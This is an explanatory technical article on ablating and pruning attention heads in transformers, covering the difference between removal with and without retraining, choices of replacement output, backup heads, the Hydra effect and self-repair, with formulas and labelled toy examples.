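# What pruning attention heads, with and without retraining, shows about what the heads do

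## Removing an attention head, and the two questions a removal can answer

Attention heads are small parallel units inside a transformer, the type of neural network behind today's large language models. A transformer handles text as tokens (words or pieces of words), and its attention heads move information from one token position to another. Pruning a head means removing it from a trained model. Engineers prune heads to make models smaller and faster. Researchers who study how models work prune them to find out whether they contribute to the output. If the output gets worse without a head, the head was probably contributing something, and if it doesn't, perhaps the head was not.

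How far that inference holds depends on what the experimenter does after removing the head. If the experimenter leaves the remaining weights (the numbers set by training) unchanged and measures the damage at once, the result bears on whether the trained network needs the head. If the experimenter first trains the network further without the head, the result bears on whether the network can learn to do without it. A network may be able to learn to do without a head that was essential before the further training.

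### What a head computes, and how a gate removes it

A transformer keeps one vector, a list of numbers, for each token position and updates it at each layer. Jurafsky and Martin (2025), in *Speech and Language Processing*, illustrate the need for attention with the unfinished sentence "The chicken didn't cross the road because it". The vector at "it" should carry information about both the chicken and the road, since the sentence could continue about either.

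An attention head multiplies the vector at each position by three weight matrices to get a query, a key and a value. It then takes the dot product of the query at "it" with the key at each position up to and including "it" to get a similarity score for each. It rescales the scores and applies a function called softmax, which turns them into positive weights that sum to one. The head uses these weights to add up the value vectors, so if "chicken" and "road" get most of the weight, their values dominate the sum. A final matrix, the output projection, maps the sum back to the full width of the model's vectors. In the original transformer, each position had a vector of 512 numbers, and each layer had 8 heads whose value vectors held 64 numbers each.

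The result does not replace the old vector. The layer adds it on. Researchers call the running sum at each position the residual stream: it starts as the token's initial vector, and every head and feed-forward layer (the other main component of a transformer) reads from it and adds its own output to it. Textbook formulas hide this a little, because they place the results of all heads in a layer end to end and multiply the whole by one large output matrix. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, point out that the same arithmetic splits into separate terms. Cut the large matrix into one block W per head, write r for each head's weighted sum of values, and the layer's update is

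x_new = x + W₁r₁ + W₂r₂ + … + W_H r_H

where x is the residual stream before the attention layer and H is the number of heads. Since the heads enter as a sum, an experimenter can delete one term and leave the others in that layer untouched. All it takes is a gate g in front of each term:

x_new = x + g₁W₁r₁ + g₂W₂r₂ + … + g_H W_H r_H

The head is on when g = 1 and off when g = 0. Michel, Levy and Neubig (2019), in *Are Sixteen Heads Really Better than One?*, use this on/off gate on finished models. Voita, Talbot and colleagues (2019), in *Analyzing Multi-Head Self-Attention*, use a gate that can also take values between 0 and 1 while training continues. In both papers, each head's gate is independent of the input, so a closed gate silences the head on every sentence.

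The gate has to act on r, before the output projection, because afterwards every coordinate of the layer's output mixes contributions from all heads. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, found an existing program that mistakenly set a head-sized slice of the projected output to zero. In GPT-2 small, a 2019 language model with 12 heads per layer, this deletes a twelfth of the coordinates of every head's contribution and leaves the other eleven twelfths of the target head's contribution in place. On a word-copying task, the effects measured this way had a correlation of only 0.057 with the effects of correct removal, and the two lists of the five most important heads did not overlap.

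*Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* (2025) applies the same operation to single heads in more recent models, from the Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 families. In many current models, several query heads share one key-value head. In these models, *Prune, Update and Trim* (2026) removes the key-value head and all the query heads that depend on it. A "head" in a pruning result may therefore be a group of heads, so counts of removed heads may not be comparable across papers.

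### Two ways of measuring the damage

Researchers compare a pruned model with an intact one by measuring how well each performs. A language model first gives every token in its vocabulary a raw score, called a logit, and softmax turns the logits into probabilities. In an example from *Large Language Models*, another chapter of the Jurafsky and Martin textbook, the tokens "all" and "the" have logits of 1.2 and 0.9 and probabilities of 0.44 and 0.33. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the token that actually came next, averaged over the test text. If that token was "all", its loss in this example is 0.82. Perplexity is the exponential of the loss, and can be read as the number of equally likely tokens the model is in effect choosing among. The older translation studies usually use BLEU, which Papineni (2002) describes as measuring how many short word sequences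 a machine translation shares with professional human translations, with a penalty for brevity.

Experiments on a single, well-defined behaviour often use the logit difference, which is the logit of the right answer minus the logit of a specific wrong one. A difference of 3.0 means that the model assigns the right answer about twenty times the probability of the wrong one (e³ ≈ 20), and a difference of 1.0 means about 2.7 times.

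Now let S be the set of heads to remove, let w be the weights of the trained model, and let L stand for the loss on some test data. Removal without retraining measures

F(S) = L(w, heads S off) − L(w, all heads on)

Both terms use the same weights and differ only in the gates. A positive F means the removal did harm. F can also be negative, because a head can make predictions worse.

Removal with retraining needs two training runs. One starts from w with the heads S off and ends at new weights w_S. The other starts from w with every head on, goes through the same extra training, and ends at w₀. Then

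R(S) = L(w_S, heads S off) − L(w₀, all heads on)

The second run, which trains the unpruned model further, is easy to leave out. Suppose it would have lowered that model's loss from 2.00 to 1.90, and the pruned model finishes at 1.98. Then R = 1.98 − 1.90 = 0.08, so pruning raised the loss. Without the second run, the pruned model could only be compared with the original model's 2.00, and pruning would seem to have lowered the loss by 0.02 because the extra training hid the harm.

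F is a property of one trained network and the data used to test it. The choice of data can matter a great deal. In *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* (2026), switching off heads that looked redundant on one language-modelling benchmark left the benchmark score unchanged or improved it, but cut the models' reproduction of memorised text, which the benchmark did not measure, by 44 to 94 per cent.

R also depends on the test data, and on every choice made in the retraining: which data was used, how much of it, which optimiser (the procedure that adjusts the weights), and which weights were free to change. The clearest evidence on data and budget comes from work that removed other parts of the network, so it applies to heads only by analogy. *OPTIMA* (2025) reports that after half of a model's individual weights were removed, fine-tuning on 128 text samples recovered at most 0.17 percentage points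 of accuracy in a smaller model and nothing in a larger one, whereas serious retraining of such models takes billions of tokens. *From LLMs to LRMs* (2026) found that retraining worked best on the corpus that the model had originally learned from. *A Free Lunch in LLM Compression* (2025) found that repairing a pruned model with programming data instead of general web text raised its score on a coding test by 60 per cent. R is therefore hard to interpret without knowing how the model was retrained, and a large R may mean only that it was retrained too little.

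### Four invented cases

A toy example with invented numbers shows how F and R can differ. An intact model has a logit difference of 3.0 on some question, and the experimenter removes one head. The head "writes" its direct effect, which is the part of the 3.0 that comes straight from its own output, excluding what later components do with that output.

In case A the head writes 0. Removal leaves the difference at 3.0, and retraining has nothing to repair. This is an idle head.

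In case B, the removed head is a covered head that writes 2.0. When it is removed, a later head writes 1.8 more than before, so the difference falls only to 2.8. This happens without retraining, because the later head responds to the altered residual stream within the same forward pass, an effect known as self-repair. Retraining brings the difference to 2.9.

In case C the head again writes 2.0, but no other component makes up for its removal, and the difference drops to 1.0. Retraining then brings the difference back up to 2.9. The remaining weights had enough spare capacity to learn the head's share of the task.

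Case D starts like C, with a fall from 3.0 to 1.0. This time retraining gets only as far as 1.1.

To turn these figures into losses, we assume that the right answer and the named wrong one are the only possible outputs, so the loss at a logit difference d is ln(1 + e^−d). We also assume that the same extra training leaves the unpruned model at 3.0.

| Case | Head writes | Difference after removal | Difference after retraining | F | R |
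|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 0 | 0 |
| B | 2.0 | 2.8 | 2.9 | 0.010 | 0.005 |
| C | 2.0 | 1.0 | 2.9 | 0.265 | 0.005 |
| D | 2.0 | 1.0 | 1.1 | 0.265 | 0.239 |

Without retraining, A and B look alike, because an F of 0.010 is small enough to be lost in the noise of many experiments. Yet the head in B supplied two thirds of the intact model's margin, while the head in A supplied none. After retraining, C looks like A and B too. Someone who saw only the R column would conclude that the model can do without all three heads, even though removing the head in C cut the margin by two thirds before retraining. Only D stands out in that column, and with longer retraining it might look like C.

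Accuracy would not have shown any of this damage, because the right answer keeps the higher logit in every cell of the table. Huang makes the same point about real measurements. When a model gets nearly everything right, removing a head can considerably lower the model's confidence without changing any of its answers, but the log-probability of the right answer still falls.

The idle and covered heads both have counterparts in real models. *Surgical Repair of Collapsed Attention Heads in ALiBi Transformers* (2026) describes heads much like the idle one in case A, which attend only to the marker at the start of the text and so add almost nothing to the residual stream. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) examines eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small, which correspond to the covered head in case B. They rank low when each is removed alone from the intact model, but near the top once the heads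 they back up have been removed.

The toy example assumes that contributions to the logits simply add up, but transformers also rescale the residual stream at each layer according to its overall spread, a step called layer normalisation. Removing a head changes the size of the residual stream vector, and so changes the scale at which later layers receive everything else in it. In a real network, removing a head that wrote 2.0 to a logit would therefore probably not lower that logit by exactly 2.0. *High-Layer Attention Pruning with Rescaling* (Liu and Liu, 2025) corrects for the change in size after pruning.

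### Citing one kind of result for the other kind of claim

Papers on head pruning, including recent ones, often make the mistake of treating the two measurements as the same. Michel and colleagues removed heads from finished models and left the other weights unchanged, while Voita and colleagues kept training the model as the gates closed. *Choosing the Number of Attention Heads from Intrinsic Dimension* (2026) distinguishes the two, describing removal at test time in one sentence and pruning during training in another.

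Kadem and Zheng (2026), in *Interpreting Transformers Through Attention Head Intervention*, cite both studies for a single claim, that models can lose most of their heads without catastrophic harm. They describe Voita and colleagues' trainable gates correctly at one point, but later say the study switched off 48 heads one at a time and recorded the damage, which would measure F. *Complementary Attention Head Pruning for Efficient Transformers* (Livertovsky, Somin and Singer, 2026) summarises the finding as heads that can be "safely removed" and leaves out the training that made the removal safe. *Thinking Sparks!* (2025) is a milder case. It interprets its own results only as evidence of what happens under complete removal, yet lists Voita and colleagues among the precedents for that kind of test.

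The omission matters because of case C. A reader who mistakes a small R for a small F will conclude that the original network hardly used the head, when it may have relied on the head heavily and learned a substitute afterwards. Case C also shows that a large F doesn't prove the task requires the head.

A related error, possible even without confusing the two measurements, is to conclude that a head has no function because removing it does little harm. The head in case B has a function, yet its removal does little harm. *DDCL-INCRT* (Cirrincione, 2026) calls the vast majority of heads "functionally dispensable" because removing them does little harm. The phrase is fair if it means that the score survives without them, but too strong if it means that they have no function.

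There is one direction in which a result of one kind does support a claim of the other. The pruned model begins its retraining with a loss of L(w) + F(S). Provided that training does not make it worse on the test data, it ends no higher than that. Write G for the amount by which the same training lowers the unpruned model's loss. Subtracting one end point from the other gives

R(S) ≤ F(S) + G

When a model had little left to learn, G is close to zero, so a small F guarantees a small R. But R can be small even when F is large, as in case C, where R is 0.005 and F is more than fifty times that.

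## How to remove heads without retraining, and what such removals have shown

The damage F depends on how an experimenter removes heads and tests the model, as well as on which heads are removed. Even with every other weight fixed, the experimenter must choose what replaces a head's output, whether later heads' attention patterns can change in response, how many heads to remove at a time, and what to test the model on. Each of these choices can make a head look much more or less important than it is.

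### What takes the place of the head's output

A closed gate replaces the head's output with zeros, a somewhat arbitrary value. The output on an input x can be written as m + v(x), where m is the head's average output over some dataset and v(x) is the part that changes with the input. The later layers were trained with m always present, so they may depend on it as a constant. *Interpreting Affine Recurrence Learning in GPT-style Transformers* (2024) repeats an extreme example from the researcher Neel Nanda, a head that adds 100 to the residual stream on every input. Zeroing this head could badly damage the model, even though its output carries no information about the input.

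Mean replacement keeps m and drops only v(x). Resampling puts in the head's output on some other, randomly chosen input x′. If M is the squared length of m, and V the average squared length of v(x), the replacements disturb the head's output by different amounts:

| Replacement | What happens to the output | Average squared change |
|---|---|---|
| Zero | loses m and v(x) | M + V |
| Mean | loses v(x) | V |
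| Output on another input | loses v(x), gains v(x′) | 2V |

Removing the same head can change its output by a larger or smaller amount, depending on what replaces it. All three replacements (zero, the mean output, and an output resampled from another input) can also put the model into states that never occur in normal use. Zeroing takes away a constant that was always there. If a head copies one of two names, its mean output is half of each, which the head never produces. A resampled output is realistic, but it comes from another sentence, so later layers may receive a name that isn't in the text.

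The mean also depends on the dataset. *Transformer Circuit Faithfulness Metrics are not Robust* (2024) points out that mean replacement and resampling delete only the information that varies across the dataset. This helps to isolate one behaviour from general grammar, but a head that makes the same useful contribution to every test prompt will appear to do nothing.

A more careful version of resampling takes the head's replacement output from a matched input. For example, GPT-2 small completes "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to" with "John", and the matched prompt is the same sentence with other names. The replacement output then fits the rest of the sentence. However, someone has to design such pairs for every task, and the replacement still carries some information about the original sentence, such as its structure.

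Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, distinguish two ways that replacing a head's output can do harm. The replacement deletes the head's information about the input, which is the effect the experimenter wants to measure. It may also "spoof" the later layers, by making them treat the input as a different one or by giving them a combination of signals that never occurred in training. To reduce the second effect, Li and Janson search for the constant output that does the least damage on the task. No replacement that ignores the input can do less damage on average, because the expected damage from a random replacement is an average over constants that are each at least as damaging as the best one.

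Li and Janson tested the best constant on the heads and feed-forward layers of GPT-2 small, using the sentences about Mary and John. For the median component, it did 11.1 per cent as much damage as zeros, 33.0 per cent as much as the mean, and 17.7 per cent as much as resampling. So for a typical component, about eight ninths of the harm from zeroing was not due to the loss of information about the input. Kadem and Zheng call zeroing "a clear test of necessity", which seems too strong given these figures. A limitation of the best constant is that Li and Janson find it by gradient descent on the task, so the experiment includes a small amount of training even though the model's weights stay fixed.

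Other results suggest that the choice between zeros and means matters less for the most important heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) removed the five heads of Llama-3.1-8B that mattered most for GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. The score fell by 40.6 percentage points with zeros and by 36.3 with means, a difference well within the spread between runs. This is compatible with Li and Janson's result, because their ratios describe the median component, and most components matter little to any one task. When a head contributes little, the side effects of the replacement can easily exceed its contribution. *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) is also consistent with this explanation. It cut a model down to the components that one task needed, and found that the reduced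 model needed more of them when zeros replaced the rest.

### Whether later heads may change where they attend

Removing a head changes the input to every later head, and so may change where those heads attend. A full removal allows these changes in attention, but Olsson, Elhage and colleagues (2022), in *In-context Learning and Induction Heads*, mainly report an alternative they call pattern-preserving, which prevents them. They first run the intact model, record all its attention patterns and discard its output. They then run the model again with the chosen head's output set to zero, and force every head to use the recorded patterns. Later heads still receive altered information, but they move it between the same positions as before.

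In a model made only of attention layers, each head is a linear operation once the attention patterns are fixed. Apart from layer normalisation, the logits are then a sum of terms, and removing a head subtracts exactly the terms that pass through it. This does not hold for ordinary transformers, because their feed-forward layers are not linear.

The two methods can give opposite results for the same head. An induction head continues repeated text. When the current token has occurred before, the head attends to the token that followed it last time and makes that token more likely. To find the right position, it relies on a head in an earlier layer, which steers the induction head's attention by writing into each position what the previous token was. If the experimenter removes the earlier head but keeps the recorded patterns, the induction head still attends to the right place and the earlier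 head looks unimportant, whereas a full removal would show that the induction head depends on it.

Full removal has the opposite problem, because its effects also include disruption that has little to do with the information the head passes on. This disruption can be extensive. When *Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* zeroed 729 of the 1,200 heads in GPT-2 XL, the remaining heads spread their attention much more widely. Their average entropy, a measure of this spread, was 3.53 on memorised text, against 1.27 for all heads before pruning. The removal of narrowly focused heads cannot fully explain this increase, because the 471 remaining heads had a higher total entropy (1,664) than all 1,200 heads had before pruning (1,528).

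Freezing the attention patterns prevents these knock-on effects, and also prevents any self-repair that works by redirecting attention. Freezing is therefore better for measuring what a head's output contributes when attention stays fixed, while full removal is better for measuring how much the running model depends on the head.

### One head, many heads, or all but one

Michel and colleagues zeroed heads in all three of the usual quantities, and their 2019 results are still the standard reference. They used two trained models. One was a large English-to-French translation transformer with 288 heads, 16 per layer in 6 layers for each of three kinds of attention: within the source sentence (encoder), within the translation (decoder), and from the translation to the source (encoder-decoder). The other was BERT, with 12 layers of 12 heads, which they had fine-tuned to judge whether one sentence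 follows from another.

Michel and colleagues first removed heads one at a time. The intact translation model scored 36.05 BLEU, and removing one encoder head changed this by between -0.53 and +0.24. Only 8 of the 96 encoder heads made a statistically significant difference when removed, and in four of those eight cases the score rose. The paper concludes that most heads are redundant "given the rest of the model". Removing a single head measures what it adds when all the others are present, which is little evidence of what would happen if several were removed together.

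Next, to find out how many heads a layer needs, they switched off every head in a layer except the best one. In BERT, this never lowered accuracy by more than one percentage point, and none of the changes was statistically significant. Most layers of the translation model also needed only one head, but reducing the last encoder-decoder layer to one head lowered the BLEU score by 13.56 points.

These figures slightly overstate the pruned model's performance, because Michel and colleagues picked the best head on the same data they used for the score. When they picked it on one dataset and tested on another, BERT's layers still showed no significant loss, but half of the translation model's layers did. The last encoder-decoder layer now lost 18.89 BLEU, though the different test set may explain part of the change.

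Removing heads cumulatively from the whole network requires an order, since 144 heads have far too many subsets to try them all. Michel and colleagues ranked the heads by

I_h = average of |∂L/∂g_h|

where L is here the loss on one example. This is the slope of the loss as the gate starts to close. The absolute value keeps examples where the head helps from cancelling those where it hurts. They removed the lowest-ranked tenth of the heads, then the next tenth, and so on. About 20 per cent of the translation heads and 40 per cent of BERT's heads went without noticeable loss, after which performance dropped sharply. Ranking the heads by their single-removal damage gave worse results.

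Nearly all encoder heads could be removed individually with little damage, but only about a fifth of the translation model's heads could be removed together, so the damage from single removals does not simply add up. The share of heads that can be removed is not fixed by the architecture at 20 or 40 per cent, since BERT models fine-tuned for other tasks could lose up to 50 or 60 per cent. The translation model still had a BLEU score of around 30 when either kind of self-attention was cut to a fifth of its heads, but losing more than 60 per cent of the encoder-decoder heads was catastrophic.

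The number of heads that could be removed also depended on how long the model had trained. In a smaller translation model, after one or two passes through the training data, performance fell steadily with each additional 10 per cent of heads removed, as if all heads were about equally important. From the tenth pass on, up to 40 per cent of heads could be removed while the model kept 85 to 90 per cent of its score.

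Michel and colleagues also repeated the single removals on text from a different domain. The effects on the two datasets had a correlation above 0.5, and the heads with the largest effects tended to be the same. They take this as a sign that the most important heads are "universally" important, which may be right for the top few. But with a correlation of this size, any of the many heads with small effects could still be harmless to remove on one dataset and useful on the other.

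### Heads that attend to the first token

More recently, researchers have tried to identify removable heads in large language models in advance. A head's attention weights always sum to one, so even when nothing in the text is relevant to the head, the weight must go somewhere, often to the marker at the start of the text. In *Garbage Attention in Large Language Models*, Sok, Yeom and colleagues (2026) scored each head by the average weight it gives to that marker. They then zeroed heads one at a time in Gemma-3-4B, Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen3-4B and tested the models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic and professional knowledge.

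Removing high-scoring heads made almost no difference in any of the three models. Removing low-scoring heads had more varied effects, especially in Gemma, which has only 272 heads; the other two models each have more than a thousand. The pattern was most reliable in the deeper layers. Heads in Llama's early layers also had fairly high scores, but removing one sometimes lowered accuracy.

Removing many such heads at once gave results that depend heavily on the test:

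| Model and pruning ratio | Measure | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, 12.5% | average of eight multiple-choice tests | 0.649 | 0.643 |
| Qwen3-4B, 12.5% | GSM8K | 0.861 | 0.317 |
| Gemma-3-12B, 12.5% | GSM8K | 0.715 | 0.667 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 25% | average of eight multiple-choice tests | 0.673 | 0.631 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, 25% | perplexity (lower is better) | 7.71 | 20.55 |

Pruning heads from Qwen3-4B barely lowered its multiple-choice scores but cut its GSM8K score by almost two thirds. A plausible reason is that a multiple-choice answer only has to outrank a few alternatives once, whereas a written solution runs to many tokens and a single error can spoil it. Which pruning method looks better also depends on the measure. On Llama at 25 per cent pruning, a rival method called Wanda-SP kept perplexity down to 10.75, but its multiple-choice average was only 0.572.

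Sok and colleagues describe these heads as dumping grounds for surplus attention. The single removals support this for MMLU. The drop on GSM8K shows that, at least in Qwen3-4B, the removed heads together did something that long solutions need. Some of them may be dormant on one kind of text and active on another. Or the model may depend on their constant part m, since heads fixed on the same marker add nearly the same vector every time. Sok and colleagues replaced the heads' outputs with zeros and did not rescale what was left, so repeating the experiment with mean outputs would help distinguish these explanations.

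### What it means when the score goes up

A model sometimes does better without one of its heads. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* zeroed single heads in four layers of each of four models and tested them on 500 competition mathematics problems. In Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, removing one head in layer 15 raised accuracy on counting and probability by 16 per cent. The paper suggests that some heads contribute "redundant or even harmful information".

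Chance could account for much of a gain like this. The test contains only 38 counting and probability problems, so 16 per cent is about six problems. The model has 12 heads per layer, or 48 candidates in four layers, and the reported gain is the best score from removing any of them minus the unpruned score on the same problems. If no head had any real effect and each removal just reshuffled some answers, so that the number correct varied with a standard deviation of three, the best of 48 would beat the unpruned model by six or seven problems on average.

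A gain in one category can also come with losses in others. Removing head 9 in layer 21 of the same model raised accuracy on counting and probability from 63 to 82 per cent, but lowered it on precalculus from 66 to 59 per cent. Accuracy over all 500 problems rose from about 74 to 75 per cent.

The second half of the paper provides better evidence. It trains a system on one set of problems to choose which head to remove for each new question, then tests it on other problems, so a lucky pick in the first set brings no advantage in the second. The system beat ordinary sampling, and its lead was largest when it had one to four attempts per question. This supports the claim that removing the right head for a particular question can help, but it does not show that any one head is harmful in general.

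*Thinking Sparks!* reports a similar case. A 7-billion-parameter reasoning model's score on the 2024 AIME, a mathematics competition, rose from 40.0 to 53.3 per cent when five to ten heads that had become active during its reasoning training were zeroed. Zeroing a different group, heads active in the model it was built from, also gave 53.3 per cent. The rise amounts to four more correct answers out of 30, and the model's answers involved random sampling. On another competition, the AMC, zeroing the first group lowered the score from 81.9 to 78.3 per cent.

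The choice of measure can also make removing a head look like an improvement. Olsson and colleagues measure in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. In small attention-only models, almost all of this difference came from induction heads, and removing most other heads increased it. They explain that those removals damage ordinary prediction, which leaves more tokens that in-context learning can help predict. With invented numbers, the loss might rise from 3.0 to 3.3 at token 50 and from 2.6 to 2.8 at token 500. The model then predicts worse at both positions, but its in-context learning score rises from 0.4 to 0.5.

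### Unneeded for what?

*Fewer Heads, Fewer Memories* is perhaps the clearest demonstration that whether a head is needed depends on what is measured. The experiment froze all the weights of GPT-2 XL and put an on/off gate on each of its 1,200 heads. An optimiser then adjusted the gates for 1,000 steps to find the smallest set of heads that could be kept without raising the loss on WikiText, a collection of Wikipedia articles. It closed 729 gates, and perplexity on separate WikiText text improved from 10.08 to 9.16.

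The same removal cut verbatim recall by 91.5 per cent. Given the first 32 tokens of a sequence from its training data, the model reproduced the next 32 exactly for 5,540 sequences before pruning and 473 afterwards. Whether the 729 heads seem redundant or essential therefore depends on whether they are judged by the WikiText result or by recall.

The 91.5 per cent figure also needs careful interpretation, because exact reproduction is a strict standard. If the pruned model got each memorised token right with a probability of 0.926, independently of the others, it would reproduce all 32 in only 8.5 per cent of cases. A moderate loss per token could therefore produce the whole effect. This is consistent with the measured margins between the model's top two logits, which halved on memorised text, from 7.68 to 3.86. On other text, they fell only from 2.02 to 1.76.

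A second run replaced WikiText with LAMBADA, which tests whether a model can predict the last word of a passage. This time the optimiser closed 558 gates, on a different set of heads. LAMBADA accuracy stayed about the same (0.613 before, 0.615 after), but recall fell by about 80 per cent. The heads that appeared redundant therefore depended on the text used to find them.

The result depends on which heads are removed. Removing 729 of GPT-2 XL's heads (61 per cent) at random raised WikiText perplexity to 146.82 on average. The optimiser had found one particular combination that suited Wikipedia text, which OpenAI had left out of GPT-2's training data. Some of the improvement in perplexity may therefore come from adapting the model to a new kind of text, in which case the closed heads did not necessarily worsen its predictions on the text it was trained on.

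### Why a large drop is ambiguous too

Large effects, like small ones, can be hard to interpret. If a model collapses without retraining when a head's output is replaced, that doesn't prove the head is important. The model may have lost a function the head performed, or later layers may be unable to handle the unfamiliar input.

In three of the four models in the competition mathematics experiment, zeroing head 3 in the first layer reduced accuracy to nearly zero. *Structured Pruning for Diverse Best-of-N Reasoning Optimization* did not investigate why. The head might do something indispensable for mathematics, or it might equally add a large constant that every later layer depends on, as in Nanda's example, in which case the drop would be very little evidence that the head does anything specific to mathematics.

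A result in *Thinking Sparks!* raises the same doubt. In a small reasoning model, zeroing a group of heads linked to trivia questions reduced the score to zero on all four tests, three of them in mathematics. Losing some factual knowledge is unlikely to have such an effect, so the model probably stopped producing usable answers. In a larger model of the same family, removing the corresponding heads did no comparable damage, and two of the four scores went up.

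Olsson and colleagues describe one way this can happen. A neuron in a feed-forward layer responds when its total input passes a certain level. Removing a head can shift that total on every input and break the neuron, even if the head had no meaningful role.

Further measurements can make one of the two explanations more likely. If a drop persists when the mean or the best constant replaces the zeros, a missing constant is not the cause. Damage confined to one ability also points to a lost function, since a generally disrupted model should do badly at everything. In *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models*, a lost function better explains the effect of removing the five heads. Their removal lowered the GSM8K score nearly as much with means as with zeros, but lowered general performance by only 1.0 in either case. Removing five random heads lowered the GSM8K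 score by about 6, with a spread between runs of about the same size.

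## Why the output can survive the loss of a working head

In the invented case B, one head supplied two thirds of the model's margin, but removing it did almost no harm because a later head made up for the loss. Researchers first found this behaviour in a real language model by accident, while working out how GPT-2 small completes sentences about two people.

### Backup heads in GPT-2 small

In *Interpretability in the Wild*, Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022) studied the kind of sentence about Mary and John that Li and Janson later used. The task, which they call indirect object identification (IOI), is to continue "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to" with "Mary". Across 100,000 prompts, GPT-2 small gave the right name a higher logit than the wrong one 99.3 per cent of the time, and the average logit difference was 3.56.

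Wang and colleagues traced the answer to a circuit of 26 of the model's 144 heads. Some of these heads detect that "John" occurs twice. Others carry this information to the end of the prompt, where it steers later heads away from "John". The name-mover heads then attend to the remaining name, "Mary", and copy it to the output.

The three name movers are heads 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0 (layer 9, head 6, and so on, counting from zero). Wang and colleagues found them by measuring each head's direct effect, which meant changing what the head sends to the output while holding all other heads at their normal values. The name movers had the largest positive effects. Two other heads, 10.7 and 11.10, worked against the right answer, so Wang and colleagues named them negative name movers.

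When Wang and colleagues removed all three name movers, the logit difference fell by only 5 per cent, even though these heads seemed to perform the last step of the task. They replaced the heads' outputs with averages over similar sentences containing three unrelated names, which deletes the information about which name to output. *Conditional Co-Ablation* repeated the removal in its own setup and found a fall of 0.28 from 2.57, or about 11 per cent.

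Other heads that had helped only slightly in the intact model were now the main contributors, head 11.10 did less harm, and head 10.7 even helped. Wang and colleagues called the eight strongest new contributors backup name movers. Four of them behave much like ordinary name movers, two attend equally to both names, and two attend mainly to the repeated name.

At least two of the eight heads, 9.0 and 9.7, cannot have compensated for the lost heads. They are in the same layer as 9.6 and 9.9, and all heads in a layer read the same residual stream, so removing name movers from layer 9 or later cannot change what these two write. Wang and colleagues chose the eight by how much they contributed after the removal, not by how much their contribution had grown.

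Wang and colleagues guessed that the compensation came from dropout, a training technique that switches off random parts of the network at each step. Training this way favors models that still work when parts are missing.

### The Hydra effect

McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, studied a 7-billion-parameter model, trained without dropout, from DeepMind's Chinchilla family. They used 1,209 factual prompts, such as "Honus Wagner professionally plays the sport of". They removed one attention layer at a time, with all its heads, by replacing its output with its output on each of 15 other prompts in turn.

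For each layer, they measured its direct effect on the logit of the model's top answer and how much that logit fell when they removed the layer. For most layers and prompts, the fall was smaller than the direct effect. One would expect it to be at least as large, because removal takes away the layer's own contribution and may also damage later layers that use it.

In one example, removing the attention heads of layer 18 made those of layer 20 contribute much more, while other attention layers hardly changed. This is called the Hydra effect, after the monster that grew new heads when one was cut off. Several feed-forward layers had been lowering the logit of the top answer, and they lowered it less once the attention layer that promoted it was gone. In the middle of the network, where compensation was strongest, the changes in attention and feed-forward layers together restored about 70 per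 cent of the lost logit.

Compensation therefore does not require dropout, although dropout could have strengthened it in GPT-2. McGrath and colleagues conjecture that ordinary training may sometimes break parts of a network and so reward robustness, as dropout does.

The compensation was most regular at layer 23 of 32, where a linear fit to the removed layer's direct effect explained 92 per cent of the variance in compensation. Almost all of the compensation at that layer came from feed-forward layers counteracting the output less than before. The name "Hydra effect" is a little misleading here, since other heads did not replace the lost ones.

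### Measuring self-repair for a single head

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, turned the comparison into a definition that works for individual heads:

self-repair = Δlogit − ΔDE

Here Δlogit is the change in the correct token's logit when the head is removed, and ΔDE is the change in the head's own direct effect. Suppose a head has a direct effect of 0.5, and removing the head reduces this to about zero, so ΔDE is −0.5. If the logit falls by only 0.2, self-repair is −0.2 − (−0.5) = 0.3. For the logit difference in case B, the same formula gives −0.2 − (−2.0) = 1.8.

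With no self-repair, removing a head lowers the logit by exactly the head's direct effect. If self-repair is larger than the direct effect, the logit rises. Negative self-repair for a helpful head means that later components also got worse, which Rushing and Nanda call breakage and treat separately.

One study measured self-repair, in which later parts of a model compensate for a removed head, on ordinary text in models from the Pythia, GPT-2 and Llama families. It removed each head by replacing its output with the head's output on other text. Most heads have a sizeable direct effect on only a few tokens, so the study averaged each head's results over the 2 per cent of tokens where its direct effect was largest. In every family, removing many of the heads in the later layers, one at a time, led to self-repair. The repair was usually incomplete, so removing a head that mattered still lowered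 the correct token's logit somewhat.

The amount of repair varies widely from token to token. Rushing and Nanda plotted 5,000 individual tokens for each of four heads in Pythia-410M. Even for heads that showed clear repair on average, the amount ranged from almost none to more than the whole direct effect. For other heads, including one with a large direct effect, there was no clear relation between what the head wrote and how much removing it hurt the prediction. A rule such as "late heads are 70 per cent repaired" would therefore be wrong for most individual predictions, even if right on average.

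Because self-repair is incomplete, researchers can still find important heads by removing them. Rushing and Nanda point out that a few heads matter far more than the rest, so they stand out even if self-repair hides part of their effect. Errors in judging importance are more likely for borderline heads, particularly when one is repaired much more than another.

### Rescaling by the final normalisation

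Some self-repair comes from layer normalisation alone and involves no other head or neuron. The last normalisation before the logits divides the residual stream vector by a number proportional to its length, which in some models is measured after subtracting the average entry. Removing a head usually makes the vector shorter, so the model divides by a smaller number and everything left in the vector has a larger effect on the logits.

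Rushing and Nanda derive the size of this effect for a head with nothing after it except the final normalisation. Let z be the final residual stream and u the direction that raises the right token's logit, so that logit = (z·u)/S. Removing the head changes z by ΔH and the scale factor to S′. The new logit is

logit′ = (z·u + ΔH·u)/S′ = (S/S′)(logit + ΔDE)

where ΔDE = (ΔH·u)/S is the change in the head's direct effect at the original scale. Subtracting the old logit gives

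Δlogit = (S/S′ − 1) logit + (S/S′) ΔDE

and subtracting ΔDE as well gives

self-repair = (S/S′ − 1)(logit + ΔDE)

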